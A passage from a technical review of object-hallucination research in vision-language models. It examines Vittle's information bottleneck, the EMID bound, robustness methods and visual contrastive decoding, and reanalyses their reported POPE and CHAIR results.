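Oh and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why Vittle should make models more robust. It relies on effective mutual information difference (EMID), a measure that Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025) introduced earlier in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*.

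They start from the mutual information between a model's inputs and its answers. The raw figure is hard to compare across kinds of data. If it is 2.0 for everyday questions and 1.0 for medical ones, the model isn't necessarily half as good at medicine, because medical answers may simply draw on a narrower vocabulary. The researchers therefore subtract the mutual information between the inputs and the reference answers. They call the result effective mutual information, and EMID is the drop in it from familiar data $P$ to shifted data $Q$:

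$$\mathrm{EMID} = \big[I_P(X,Y_\Theta) - I_P(X,Y)\big] - \big[I_Q(X,Y_\Theta) - I_Q(X,Y)\big]$$

Here $Y_\Theta$ is the model's answer and $Y$ is the reference answer. Suppose the mutual information on clean data is 1.8 for the model's answer and 2.0 for the reference answer, and on shifted data it is 1.1 and 1.6. Effective mutual information then falls from −0.2 to −0.5, so the EMID is 0.3. A lower EMID is supposed to mean a more robust model.

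For Vittle, Oh and colleagues derive an upper limit on EMID:

$$\hat{H}\Big(\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{Z_v}\|Q_{Z_v})} + \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{Z_t}\|Q_{Z_t})} + \sqrt{\Delta_{X|Z}}\Big) + \big|H(P_{Y_\Theta})-H(P_Y)\big| + \big|H(Q_{Y_\Theta})-H(Q_Y)\big|$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence, $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$, measures how much the distribution of the model's vectors differs between clean and shifted data, and is zero when the two distributions are the same. Entropy, $H$, measures how varied the answers are, and $\hat{H}$ is a factor based on the largest entropy. The term $\Delta_{X|Z}$ measures how much the original inputs still differ once the vectors are known. Vittle pulls all vectors towards one reference distribution, which should bring the vectors of clean and corrupted images closer together and so reduce the two divergences.

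Oh and colleagues' argument that Vittle lowers the limit has a gap, because it leaves out $\Delta_{X|Z}$, which is part of the limit they proved. In their proof, the divergence between clean and corrupted inputs equals the divergence between their vectors plus half of $\Delta_{X|Z}$. The inputs are given, so that total is fixed, and any training that makes the vectors more alike increases $\Delta_{X|Z}$ by a matching amount. Oh and colleagues leave the term out on the grounds that the answer depends on the input only through the vectors. The intuition is reasonable, since a model that gives blurred and clear photographs the same vectors will also give them the same answers.

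The limit also assumes that the correct answers for a given image and question don't change under the shift, which holds for mild blur but fails when fog hides the object. It further assumes that the relationship between image vectors and text vectors stays the same in both directions. Blurring the photographs while keeping the questions unchanged seems to conflict with this, because each question now comes with a different image. The conflict is less direct for vectors than for raw inputs, because the text vectors already contain information from the image, but Oh and colleagues don't show that the assumption holds. The earlier paper by Oh, Fang and colleagues also gives a more general limit that drops such assumptions and adds terms for the changed relationships.

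### Why EMID is not a bound on hallucination

Mutual information measures how much a model's answers depend on the input, so wrong answers can have as much of it as correct ones. For example, a model might answer "yes" whenever the object is absent and "no" whenever it is present. On a balanced test, its answers carry one bit of information about the input, as the correct answers do, so its effective mutual information is zero, the same as a perfect model's. If it answers the same way on blurred images, its EMID is also zero, even though it hallucinates every absent object.

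Oh and colleagues proved a link between effective mutual information and a measure of how much a judge prefers the model's answers to the reference answers. The proof assumes that the model's answers already resemble the reference answers, with an error of at most $\delta$, and it allows the two measures to differ by up to $\delta + 4.4\,\delta^{1/8}$. Even when $\delta$ is 0.01, the allowed difference is about 2.5, so the guarantee is weak.

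Their experiments give better support. Over 61 shifts, most of them in both images and text, the rank correlation between effective mutual information and the judge's preferences ranged from 0.46 to 0.79, depending on the model and the type of shift. But the answers were open-ended, and a judge may prefer such answers for many reasons. The researchers acknowledge that their measure leaves out other aspects of quality. They also left shifts driven by misleading correlations for future work, and a table without its usual fork is one such shift.

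The measured values also don't show which version of Vittle is better. Averaged over 27 altered versions of LLaVA-Bench-COCO, the EMID was 0.026 with ordinary training, 0.025 with Vittle (F) and 0.021 with Vittle (L). Vittle (F) scored higher than Vittle (L) on the altered questions, although its EMID was almost the same as with ordinary training. Both versions did bring the vectors for clean and altered inputs closer together, cutting the divergence from 0.068 to under 0.05.

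### POPE results on original and corrupted photographs

The table sets Vittle's POPE accuracy beside the figures given earlier for ordinary training. Oh and colleagues tested only the fixed version on Prism-7B.

| Model | Training | Original images | Corrupted images | Loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | ordinary | 86.98 | 84.12 | 2.86 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Vittle (F) | 87.81 | 84.99 | 2.82 |
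| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Vittle (L) | 87.71 | 84.91 | 2.80 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | ordinary | 87.14 | 84.02 | 3.12 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Vittle (F) | 87.32 | 84.65 | 2.67 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Vittle (L) | 87.22 | 84.85 | 2.37 |
| Prism-7B | ordinary | 87.54 | 85.29 | 2.25 |
| Prism-7B | Vittle (F) | 88.11 | 85.52 | 2.59 |

In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA, Vittle (F) raises the POPE score by 0.83 points on the original photographs and 0.87 on the corrupted ones. The difference of 0.04 points is about four questions out of 9,000. Almost all of the gain on corrupted images is therefore a general improvement on POPE, and corruption lowers the model's score about as much as it did before.

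The 13-billion-parameter model provides better evidence of robustness. Vittle (L) barely changes the model's score on original photographs but adds 0.83 points on corrupted ones, which reduces the drop from corruption by about a quarter. In Prism-7B, Vittle raises both scores, but more on the original photographs, so the drop grows from 2.25 to 2.59 points. A bottleneck that reliably protected object recognition from corruption should have reduced the drop in all three models.

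Oh and colleagues suggest that Vittle does better on the original photographs because it stops the model from relying on a single source of information, such as the text. They describe this reliance as a common cause of hallucination. If they are right, the false positive rate should fall, but the published accuracies don't show whether the roughly 75 extra correct answers on these photographs come from fewer hallucinations or fewer missed objects.

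### Open-ended answers under the same corruptions

Vittle has a clearer effect on how well models answer open-ended questions about corrupted images. The table gives the judge's scores on LLaVA-Bench-COCO.

| Model | Training | Original images | Corrupted images | Loss under shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | ordinary | 77.8 | 73.4 | 4.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Vittle (F) | 76.1 | 74.2 | 1.9 |
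| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Vittle (L) | 76.7 | 73.9 | 2.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | ordinary | 76.9 | 73.5 | 3.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Vittle (F) | 76.8 | 74.2 | 2.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | Vittle (L) | 76.6 | 74.5 | 2.1 |
| Prism-7B | ordinary | 79.4 | 75.3 | 4.1 |
| Prism-7B | Vittle (F) | 79.0 | 76.2 | 2.8 |

The loss falls in every comparison, and the scores on corrupted images rise. In the smaller LLaVA, however, much of the reduction comes from lower scores on the original images. Vittle (F) cuts that model's loss by 2.5 points, of which 1.7 come from a worse score on the original images and 0.8 from a better score on the corrupted ones. In the other two models, the score on original images falls by at most 0.4 points, so a larger share of the reduction comes from better scores on corrupted images.

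Vittle's advantage is usually larger when the wording changes. With misspelt, rearranged or translated questions, the smaller LLaVA scored 72.2 after ordinary training and 74.1 with Vittle (F). When Oh and colleagues altered both the image and the language, Vittle raised Prism-7B's score from 53.8 to 63.2. They left the POPE questions unchanged, so those results don't measure any robustness to wording that Vittle provides.

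Stable answers can also be wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, the Vittle model gave exactly the same response to a clean image and a corrupted copy. A model that mentioned the same nonexistent object both times would be just as stable.

Vittle also helped with unusual questions from real users, though less evenly. Vittle (L) scored 54.6 on LLaVA-Bench in-the-Wild, compared with 51.6 for ordinary training, 168.8 compared with 156.9 on LLaVA-Bench-Wilder, and 60.4 compared with 60.0 on WildVision-Bench. These tests include unfamiliar images, but they don't measure hallucination separately. Oh and colleagues caution that a bottleneck alone does not guarantee good results on data from a completely different domain.

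### Keeping more of the image instead

Two other training methods, ROSS and LIT, instead encourage the model to retain more visual information. If compression is what reduces errors on POPE, these methods should do worse there.

ROSS, short for reconstructive visual instruction tuning, comes from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstructive Visual Instruction Tuning*. In ordinary training, the language model produces an output at each image token, but the training objective checks only the words of the answer. ROSS also requires the image outputs to contain enough detail to reconstruct the picture. A separate, frozen network first compresses the picture into a set of numbers, and the researchers add random noise to these. A small denoising network then has to predict the noise with help from the language model's image outputs. The extra loss is

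$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|J(z_t;\,h,\,t) - \epsilon\big\|^2$$

where $z_t$ is the noisy version of the picture's code at noise level $t$, $h$ the language model's image outputs, $\epsilon$ the added noise and $J$ the denoiser. Nobody needs the denoiser after training, so it doesn't slow the finished model down.

ROSS raised POPE scores by 0.2 to 0.9 points in all four combinations of language model and vision encoder that Wang and colleagues tested. With the encoder and Vicuna version used in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, the score rose from 86.3 to 87.2. Training a model to create new images from text, instead of reconstructing the input image, lowered a POPE score from 86.2 to 85.4.

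LIT, short for Learning to Instruct, has the model predict the question as well as the answer. Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, add a term to the loss:

$$-\log p(\text{question}\mid\text{image}) \;-\; \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{image, question})$$

A model can often answer a question from its wording alone, but it needs the picture to work out which question someone might ask about it. The researchers exclude standard phrases, such as instructions about the answer's format, because these are unrelated to the picture.

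LIT's results are broken down by POPE setting, while Vittle's are not. Accuracy rose from 85.17% to 85.60% in the adversarial setting and from 87.30% to 87.90% in the popular setting, but stayed at 88.47% in the random setting. The settings differ only in which absent objects they ask about, so the unequal gains must come from those objects. LIT's gain in correct rejections was about 13 objects larger in the adversarial setting than in the random setting, and about 18 larger in the popular setting. These differences are small, but they suggest that LIT made the model a little less likely to accept objects just because they are plausible or common.

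LIT also reduced hallucination in image descriptions. The share of mentioned objects that weren't in the image fell from 13.4% to 11.8%, and the share of captions with at least one such object fell from 48.6% to 46.2%. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many of the objects in the images the captions mentioned, although LIT also improved scores on a separate captioning test with MS-COCO images.

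### Opposite methods with similar POPE scores

Oh and colleagues tested ROSS and LIT on the same corrupted images as Vittle. They retrained ROSS on LLaVA's data and used the published version of LIT. They also tried restricting the model's weights with either weight decay, which discourages large values, or LoRA, which trains only small additions to the weights. All results below are for LLaVA-v1.5-7B.

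| Training | POPE: original → corrupted | Loss | Open-ended: original → corrupted | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.98 → 84.12 | 2.86 | 77.8 → 73.4 | 4.4 |
| Vittle (F) | 87.81 → 84.99 | 2.82 | 76.1 → 74.2 | 1.9 |
| ROSS | 87.79 → 84.67 | 3.12 | 74.4 → 72.0 | 2.4 |
| LIT | 87.38 → 84.21 | 3.17 | 77.5 → 72.1 | 5.4 |
| Weight decay | 87.22 → 83.97 | 3.25 | 74.1 → 72.1 | 2.0 |
| LoRA | 83.33 → 80.23 | 3.10 | 73.4 → 70.4 | 3.0 |

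ROSS and Vittle (F) differ by only 0.02 points on the original POPE photographs, although ROSS trains the model to keep image details and Vittle (F) discourages it from doing so. Compression therefore can't be necessary for a better POPE score. Both methods may discourage the model from answering from the text alone, or any moderate constraint during training may help a little. The earlier experiments with deleted image tokens also showed that POPE needs little visual detail, so scores may differ little whether a model keeps that detail or discards it.

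On corrupted POPE images, ROSS and LIT also beat ordinary training, though LIT's advantage is only 0.09 points. But on open-ended questions about corrupted images, both do worse than ordinary training. Oh and colleagues conclude that encoding more information doesn't necessarily make a model more robust.

The two methods seem to have different problems. LIT answers questions about the original images almost as well as the ordinary model, but its score drops a point more when the images are corrupted, so it seems more fragile. ROSS's score drops less than the ordinary model's. It scores low on corrupted images because it already does worse on the original ones.

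The model trained with weight decay loses 2.0 points on open-ended questions, almost as few as Vittle, but its answers are worse than the ordinary model's on both kinds of image. Vittle is the only method in the table that reduces this loss and also improves the score on corrupted images.

### How much confidence do the POPE gains deserve?

Vittle's gains on POPE are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. For an accuracy of 87% on 9,000 independent questions, the standard error is about 0.35 points. But POPE repeats its questions about present objects, and accounting for this raises the standard error to about 0.5 points. Several questions also share a photograph, and accounting for that would raise it further.

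Comparisons between two models are more precise than this suggests, because both answer the same questions and some of the chance variation cancels out. How much cancels depends on how often the models disagree, which Oh and colleagues don't report. The 0.83-point gain could well be real. The 0.04-point change in the loss is far too small to interpret, and even the larger changes in the 13-billion-parameter model and Prism-7B might be due to chance. The paper gives no results from repeated training runs, so it is also unclear how much the same model's scores would vary from run to run.

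When Oh and colleagues raised the mixing weight $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.25 and then 0.5, POPE accuracy rose from 87.22% to 87.34% and 87.71% on original photographs, and from 84.20% to 84.47% and 84.90% on corrupted ones. A steady increase is less likely to be an accident than a single good result. Scores on the 90-question open-ended test showed no such pattern for original images (77.9, 75.6 and 76.7), so a difference of a point or two on that test may mean little.

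The choice of settings probably favours Vittle slightly on the original POPE and LLaVA-Bench-COCO, because the researchers chose the layer's position and the penalty's strength by comparing average scores on these two tests. The corrupted versions are a fairer test because the researchers didn't use them to choose the settings, although they are based on the same photographs and questions. A stronger penalty improved results on POPE but not on the open-ended questions, so the default strength is a compromise.

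Errors in POPE's labels also make the gain uncertain. Judging by RePOPE's corrections, about 400 of the 4,500 "yes" labels are wrong, more than five times the number of extra questions Vittle (F) gets right. Some of the gain could come from agreeing with wrong labels, and rescoring the existing answers with the corrected labels would show how much.

All three models are also old by 2026 standards, and their training data was far less varied than that of recent models. Blur might harm a newer model less, leaving less for a bottleneck to improve, or the newer model might be fragile in ways that these models aren't. Other researchers have applied the same principle differently. Oh and colleagues cite a method by Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) that trains a bottleneck only in the projector and leaves the language model frozen. *VIB-Probe* (2026) uses a variational information bottleneck to detect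 and mitigate hallucinations rather than to make a model robust to corrupted images.

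## Do other ways of making models robust reduce object hallucination?

Other robustness methods have mixed effects on object hallucination. Vision encoders trained to resist deliberately chosen pixel changes lower a model's POPE score on ordinary photographs, while adding noise during training raises it slightly. Visual contrastive decoding, which compares a model's answers for the original image and a distorted copy, can raise POPE accuracy while making the model hallucinate more objects.

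### Encoders that resist adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are tiny image changes chosen to cause errors. The strongest attacks in the first table below change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255, yet they reduce the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on VQAv2, a set of ordinary questions about photographs, from 74.5% to zero.

The usual defence is adversarial training, which generates such perturbations during training and teaches the model to withstand them. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, applied it to CLIP, LLaVA's vision encoder, with a method called FARE. For each training image $x$, FARE searches for the altered copy $z$ whose vectors differ most from those the original encoder produces for $x$. It then adjusts the new encoder to shrink that difference:

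$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\text{original}}(x)\big\|^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the new encoder and $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any colour value. The new encoder learns to imitate the old one, so it can replace CLIP inside LLaVA without retraining the projector or language model.

An older method, TeCoA, trains the encoder to match altered ImageNet pictures to the names of their categories. This can distort the encoder's vectors for things outside those categories. LLaVA's projector uses both the direction and the length of each vector, but TeCoA compares only directions, so the lengths can drift.

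The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The number after each method is the largest change to a colour value in training. The scores under attack come from 500 random samples.

| Encoder | POPE F1, clean images | VQAv2, clean images | VQAv2, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 84.5 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 80.8 | 71.7 | 23.0 |
| FARE, 4 | 76.3 | 68.3 | 30.5 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 75.9 | 66.9 | 21.8 |
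| TeCoA, 4 | 72.2 | 63.2 | 31.7 |

All four robust encoders do worse than the original on clean images, and stronger adversarial training causes a larger drop. Schlarmann and colleagues conclude that FARE leads to less hallucination than TeCoA, but both methods lower the original model's POPE score.

Even the comparison between FARE and TeCoA is an uncertain measure of hallucination, because F1 also counts missed objects. An F1 of 72.2 could come from a model that never hallucinates but finds only 57% of the present objects, or from one that finds 90% of them but accepts 59% of the absent ones. The researchers' examples do include some hallucinations. Given an attacked photograph of a yellow train, LLaVA with the original CLIP repeated the attacker's sentence about selling stocks. With FARE it described the train, and with TeCoA it described a yellow bus at a gas station.

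In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) suspect that brief adversarial training on ImageNet makes an encoder too specialised. They instead trained a new encoder, ΔCLIP, on perturbed images from the start, using about 5.8 billion samples from the web. In two of their models, they also perturbed the images during instruction tuning, choosing each perturbation to make the model predict a wrong next word.

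| Model | POPE F1, clean images | VQAv2, clean images | VQAv2, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with original CLIP | 85.9 | 76.6 | 0.3 |
| LLaVA with FARE, 4 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 30.5 |
| LLaVA with ΔCLIP | 84.8 | 75.9 | 59.6 |
| ΔCLIP and perturbed tuning, 4 | 84.2 | 74.1 | 64.9 |
| ΔCLIP and perturbed tuning, 8 | 83.0 | 69.4 | 61.0 |

These models are far more robust than LLaVA with FARE and lose only 1.1 to 2.9 points on POPE. Wang and colleagues say that the models hallucinate far less, but they are again comparing them with earlier robust models. Adversarial training may also lower the POPE score by more than 1.1 points, because ΔCLIP is larger than the original encoder and learned from different data. An ordinary encoder of the same size, trained on the same data, might have scored above 85.9.

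Both tables report POPE scores on clean photographs, so they show how much making a model robust lowers its score on those images, but not whether it prevents hallucinations under attack. It probably prevents some, since an ordinary LLaVA fails almost completely on attacked images.

Robustness to attacks also doesn't guarantee robustness to unfamiliar photographs. Wang and colleagues tested the encoders alone on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from unusual angles and in unusual places. The original CLIP identified 68.9% of the objects, ΔCLIP 63.3% and the stronger version of FARE only 43.9%. On ImageNet, that version of FARE was less than 5 percentage points behind the original CLIP. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that robustness to artificial changes often carries over poorly to natural ones. An encoder that recognises fewer objects in unusual scenes gives the language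 model weaker evidence, so the model may rely more on its prior.

### Noise during training

*NoiseBoost* (2024) adds random noise, rather than calculated attacks, to the image features during training. The noise is meant to address the problem that a language model can rely too heavily on a few earlier words and neglect the image. In one example, a model describing a street invented people because streets usually have people. When trained with noise, the model spread its attention more evenly and described the street without errors.

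The POPE score rose from 87.2 when training without noise to between 87.9 and 88.4 at the four noise settings tested. The best setting also raised the GQA score from 62.3 to 63.4 and improved scores on the other six benchmarks in the comparison. But these are all ordinary benchmarks, so the scores don't show whether training with noise reduces the loss on noisy or blurred images.

Noise alone raised POPE scores by 0.7 to 1.2 points here, while Vittle (F), which combines noise with a penalty on information, raised them by 0.8 in the smaller LLaVA. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they make it more plausible that the noise accounts for some of Vittle's gain.

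### Instructions about absent objects

Training can also vary the question instead of the image. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* introduced LRV-Instruction, a dataset that GPT-4 generated from Visual Genome's image annotations. According to Bai and colleagues, its negative instructions mention an object that isn't in the image, give an object in the image the wrong attributes, or make a false claim about the world. *Prescribing the Right Remedy* (2024) reports that a model trained on such examples can learn to answer "no" to misleading instructions.

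Learning to say "no" might change only the model's bias, but signal detection theory suggests that this could still make the model more robust. In the earlier example of a model with prior odds of 4 to 1, blur halved $d'$ and cut accuracy from 79% to 58%. If balanced instructions brought the prior odds to 1 to 1 without changing $d'$ for either clear or blurred images, accuracy would be 84% on clear images and 69% on blurred ones, a loss of 15 points instead of 21.

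Its false positive rate on blurred images also falls, from 81% to 31%, although its visual perception has not improved. But it now misses 31% of the objects present in those images, up from 3%.

### How visual contrastive decoding works

Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) needs no training. Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, start from the observation that noisy images push models towards common and commonly paired objects. They therefore run the model twice for each word, once with the original image $v$ and once with a noisy copy $v'$, and subtract part of the second result from the first:

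$$\mathrm{logit}_{\mathrm{VCD}}(y) = (1+\alpha)\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v, q) - \alpha\,\mathrm{logit}(y \mid v', q)$$

Here $q$ is the question plus any text the model has already written, and a logit is the model's score for a word $y$ before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 1. If adding noise to the image raises a word's logit, the method lowers that word's final score.

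For a yes/no question, only the margin between "yes" and "no" matters. If it is $M$ for the original image and $M'$ for the noisy one, VCD changes it to

$$M_{\mathrm{VCD}} = M + \alpha(M - M')$$

Suppose a model is asked whether there is a fork on a table that has none. For the original photograph, its margin is +0.3, which gives "yes" a probability of 57%. For the noisy copy, the margin is +1.2, because tables usually have forks. VCD gives 0.3 + (0.3 − 1.2) = −0.6, which lowers the probability of "yes" to 35%, so the model correctly answers "no".

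The correction works only if noise moves the margin towards "yes". The table, with invented figures, shows what happens otherwise.

| Object | Original margin | Noisy margin | VCD margin | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent fork, noise favours "yes" | +0.3 | +1.2 | −0.6 | 57% → 35% |
| Absent fork, noise favours "no" | +0.3 | −1.0 | +1.6 | 57% → 83% |
| Present spoon, noise favours "no" | −0.4 | −1.5 | +0.7 | 40% → 67% |

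Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) subtracts the model's output for a noisy copy of the image from its output for the original. If the model defaults to "no" when the image is too noisy to show the object, this subtraction pushes every answer towards "yes". VCD can then correct the model when it has missed a spoon, but it also makes the model more confident about a fork it has hallucinated.

VCD also has a plausibility constraint, which removes any word whose original probability is less than $\beta$ times that of the most likely word. Leng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1. They intended the constraint to stop the subtraction from promoting absurd words, but it also affects how the model chooses between sensible ones.

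They report F1 gains on POPE of up to 7.4 points over direct sampling, in which the model picks each word at random according to its probability. A model that gives "no" a probability of 91% therefore still answers "yes" 9% of the time.

### Higher accuracy with more hallucinations

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, argue that these gains have little to do with hallucination. They tested VCD with greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely word. They also tested SID (self-introspective decoding), a related method that compares against only the least informative image tokens.

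To see how much a change of bias alone could achieve, they added two deliberately crude methods. One appends "Answer Yes if possible" to the question, and the other forces the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. The table gives percentages for LLaVA-v1.5-7B on the MS-COCO photographs, with error rates calculated from the published accuracies and yes rates.

| Method | Accuracy: random / adversarial | Missed objects | False positive rate: random / adversarial |
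|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.1 / 83.6 | 24 | 2 / 9 |
| VCD | 88.6 / 81.9 | 15 | 8 / 21 |
| SID | 87.9 / 82.3 | 20 | 5 / 16 |
| "Answer Yes if possible" | 87.6 / 83.7 | 22 | 3 / 10 |
| Close answers become "yes" | 89.6 / 83.6 | 16 | 5 / 17 |

In the random setting, VCD raises accuracy by 1.5 points but nearly quadruples the false positive rate. Accuracy rises because VCD recovers some of the many objects the ordinary model misses. In the adversarial setting, the extra hallucinations outnumber the recovered objects, so accuracy falls. The model's sensitivity, $d'$, falls in both settings, from about 2.1 to 1.8 in the adversarial one. Forcing close answers to "yes" is more accurate than VCD in both settings and produces fewer hallucinations.

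Yin and colleagues also scored the answers to the noisy images by themselves. In the random setting, LLaVA answered "yes" 28.2% of the time and was 76.7% accurate. This corresponds to a false positive rate of about 1.5%, slightly lower than on clean photographs, while the share of missed objects rose from 24% to 45%. Noise therefore made this model more cautious, as the default-answer explanation predicts, and VCD's subtraction turned that caution into extra "yes" answers. (The corresponding figures for SID can't be right. A yes rate of 23.6% on a balanced test allows an accuracy of at most 73.6%, but the paper gives 79.0%.)

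The plausibility constraint explains some of the remaining gain. In one of the researchers' examples, the model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%. The constraint removes "yes" because 8.8% is less than a tenth of 91.2%, so the model can only answer "no". On the adversarial GQA questions, the constraint alone raised LLaVA's accuracy under sampling from 75.1% to 76.3%, and full VCD reached 76.4%. In the random setting, however, the constraint produced only 1.6 points of VCD's 2.8-point gain.

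*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how VCD changes individual answers. On the 9,000 POPE questions, LLaVA-v1.5-7B wrongly answered "yes" about an absent object 257 times, and VCD pushed 96.5% of these answers further towards "yes". The average shift was +3.32 for hallucinated objects and +3.60 for correctly detected ones, so VCD barely distinguished between them.

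They then replaced VCD's adjustment with a single constant added to every question's margin. The best constant reached 86.86% accuracy, compared with 85.49% for greedy decoding, and was more accurate than all three contrastive methods they tested. They chose the constant on the same 9,000 questions they used for scoring, which favours it slightly, but a single number can't overfit that many questions by much.

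### Contrastive decoding in free descriptions

A shift towards "yes" can't raise a model's score when it writes descriptions, and VCD does poorly on this task. Yin and colleagues found that VCD increased the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 21.6% to 25.4% under greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues also tested newer models. The table gives the percentage of detailed descriptions with at least one hallucinated object.

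| Method | LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Sampling with the constraint only | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding does best in all three models and needs only one pass per word. But SID beats the constraint alone in LLaVA, so the contrast may help there. On average, SID raised the logits of real objects more than those of hallucinated ones in all three models, so Bendre and colleagues' claim that the adjustments contain no information about hallucination is too strong for SID.

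*First Logit Boosting* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that hallucinated words become more likely as a description gets longer and that VCD does not prevent this. VCD corrects each word separately, so it does nothing to stop the image's influence from fading as the description continues.

### Do other kinds of contrast work better?

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, agree with much of this criticism but argue that whether it applies depends on what the method subtracts. Besides VCD and SID, they tested ICD, which contrasts the answer with one given after a misleading instruction, and AvisC, which alters the image tokens based on how much attention they receive. The POPE results below are percentages, except for $d'$, which is calculated from the error rates.

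| Method | Missed objects | False positive rate | Accuracy | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.6 | 8.1 | 83.1 | 2.05 |
| VCD | 23.4 | 10.4 | 83.1 | 1.99 |
| ICD | 27.1 | 7.0 | 82.9 | 2.08 |
| SID | 21.7 | 8.9 | 84.7 | 2.13 |
| AvisC | 24.0 | 7.0 | 84.5 | 2.18 |

AvisC reduces both false positives and false negatives, which a change in response bias alone can't do. Chen and colleagues attribute SID's improvement to a shift towards answering "yes" because its false positive rate rises, but its sensitivity ($d'$) also rises slightly, so there may be a small real gain.

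The baseline weakens this defence. Its accuracy is more than two points below the 85.49% that LLaVA-v1.5-7B reaches with greedy decoding. This suggests that the baseline uses sampling. If the model and questions are the same, AvisC is also less accurate than greedy decoding.

A second experiment avoids yes/no answers altogether. For 2,000 MS-COCO images, the researchers gave models five objects to choose from and measured whether the contrast helped a present object $g$ against an absent one $h$:

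$$\mathrm{CGM}(g,h) = \Delta_g - \Delta_h, \qquad \Delta_w = \mathrm{logit}_{\text{original}}(w) - \mathrm{logit}_{\text{contrast}}(w)$$

A positive value means that the subtraction favours the present object. Suppose an image contains a bowl but no fork, and that when the image loses information, the logit of "bowl" falls by 2 and the logit of "fork" falls by 0.5. The value is then 1.5, and with $\alpha$ at 1 the subtraction moves "bowl" 1.5 further ahead of "fork".

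On questions with one correct option, the average value for LLaVA-1.5-7B was positive in 98.3% of cases with AvisC and 41.6% with VCD. Accuracy was 71.1% with neither method, 83.1% with AvisC and 69.2% with VCD. Tripling $\alpha$ raised accuracy to 87.2% with AvisC and lowered it to 63.3% with VCD. This is what one would expect if AvisC usually pushes in the right direction and VCD does not.

The criticism therefore holds for VCD, the best-known form of contrastive decoding, but is less certain for contrastive decoding in general. A multiple-choice test also forces the model to name something, so it can't show whether AvisC would stop a model from mentioning an absent object in a description.

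### Do hallucination remedies work on other images?

The larger version of POPE adds questions on A-OKVQA and GQA. *Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) treats these two datasets as outside the training distribution, finds that models' yes rates are particularly unbalanced on them, and proposes a method that corrects the imbalance without contrastive decoding. However, A-OKVQA uses MS-COCO images and GQA uses images from Visual Genome, which overlaps with MS-COCO, so the scenes are still mostly familiar even though the questions differ.

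VCD's effect changes even under this small shift from MS-COCO to GQA. In the adversarial setting, it raises LLaVA's false positive rate by about 12 points on both datasets. But LLaVA without VCD misses fewer objects on GQA, so VCD has fewer to recover, and accuracy falls by 2.9 points there, compared with 1.7 on MS-COCO. A gain that depends on the balance between "yes" and "no" can disappear on a dataset with a different balance.

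Methods that add evidence from outside the model have a better chance of keeping their gains. In *Semantic-Spatial Agreement Verification for Mitigating Object Hallucination in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2026) prompt an object detector with four wordings for each object and check whether it locates the object in the same part of the image each time. They use the result to adjust the yes/no margin or to remove doubtful objects from a description. Averaged over the three collections, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B rose by 1.81 points in the popular setting and 3.17 in the adversarial one. The average doesn't show how much of this came from questions outside MS-COCO. In descriptions of 500 MS-COCO images, the share with a hallucinated object fell from 49.4% to 32.8%.

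*Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Region-Aware Attention Recalibration* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger drop on CHAIR, from 53.0% to 20.4%. The method strengthens the image patches on which most of the model's attention heads agree, where attention heads are parallel components that each weigh the patches differently. The paper also used POPE and MME. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also used CHAIR and POPE with MS-COCO images, as well as MME and LLaVA-Bench.

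None of these three papers lists corrupted photographs among its main tests. Other researchers may have run such tests, but these results don't show whether the remedies still work on blurred or foggy photographs.

These methods may work less well on degraded images. If a photograph is already so noisy that more noise changes nothing, $M$ and $M'$ are equal and VCD has no effect. A detector may overlook the same blurred spoon as the language model, and the method of Ren and colleagues would then remove a real object from the description. Attention heads might agree less often about a foggy image, or agree on the wrong patch.

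The nine corruptions that Oh and colleagues applied to the POPE photographs would make a convenient test of whether a remedy still reduces hallucination when image quality drops. Researchers could run each remedy and plain greedy decoding on the original and corrupted photographs, and report missed objects and false positives separately.

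## Can a separate detector flag hallucinated objects, and does it work on new data?

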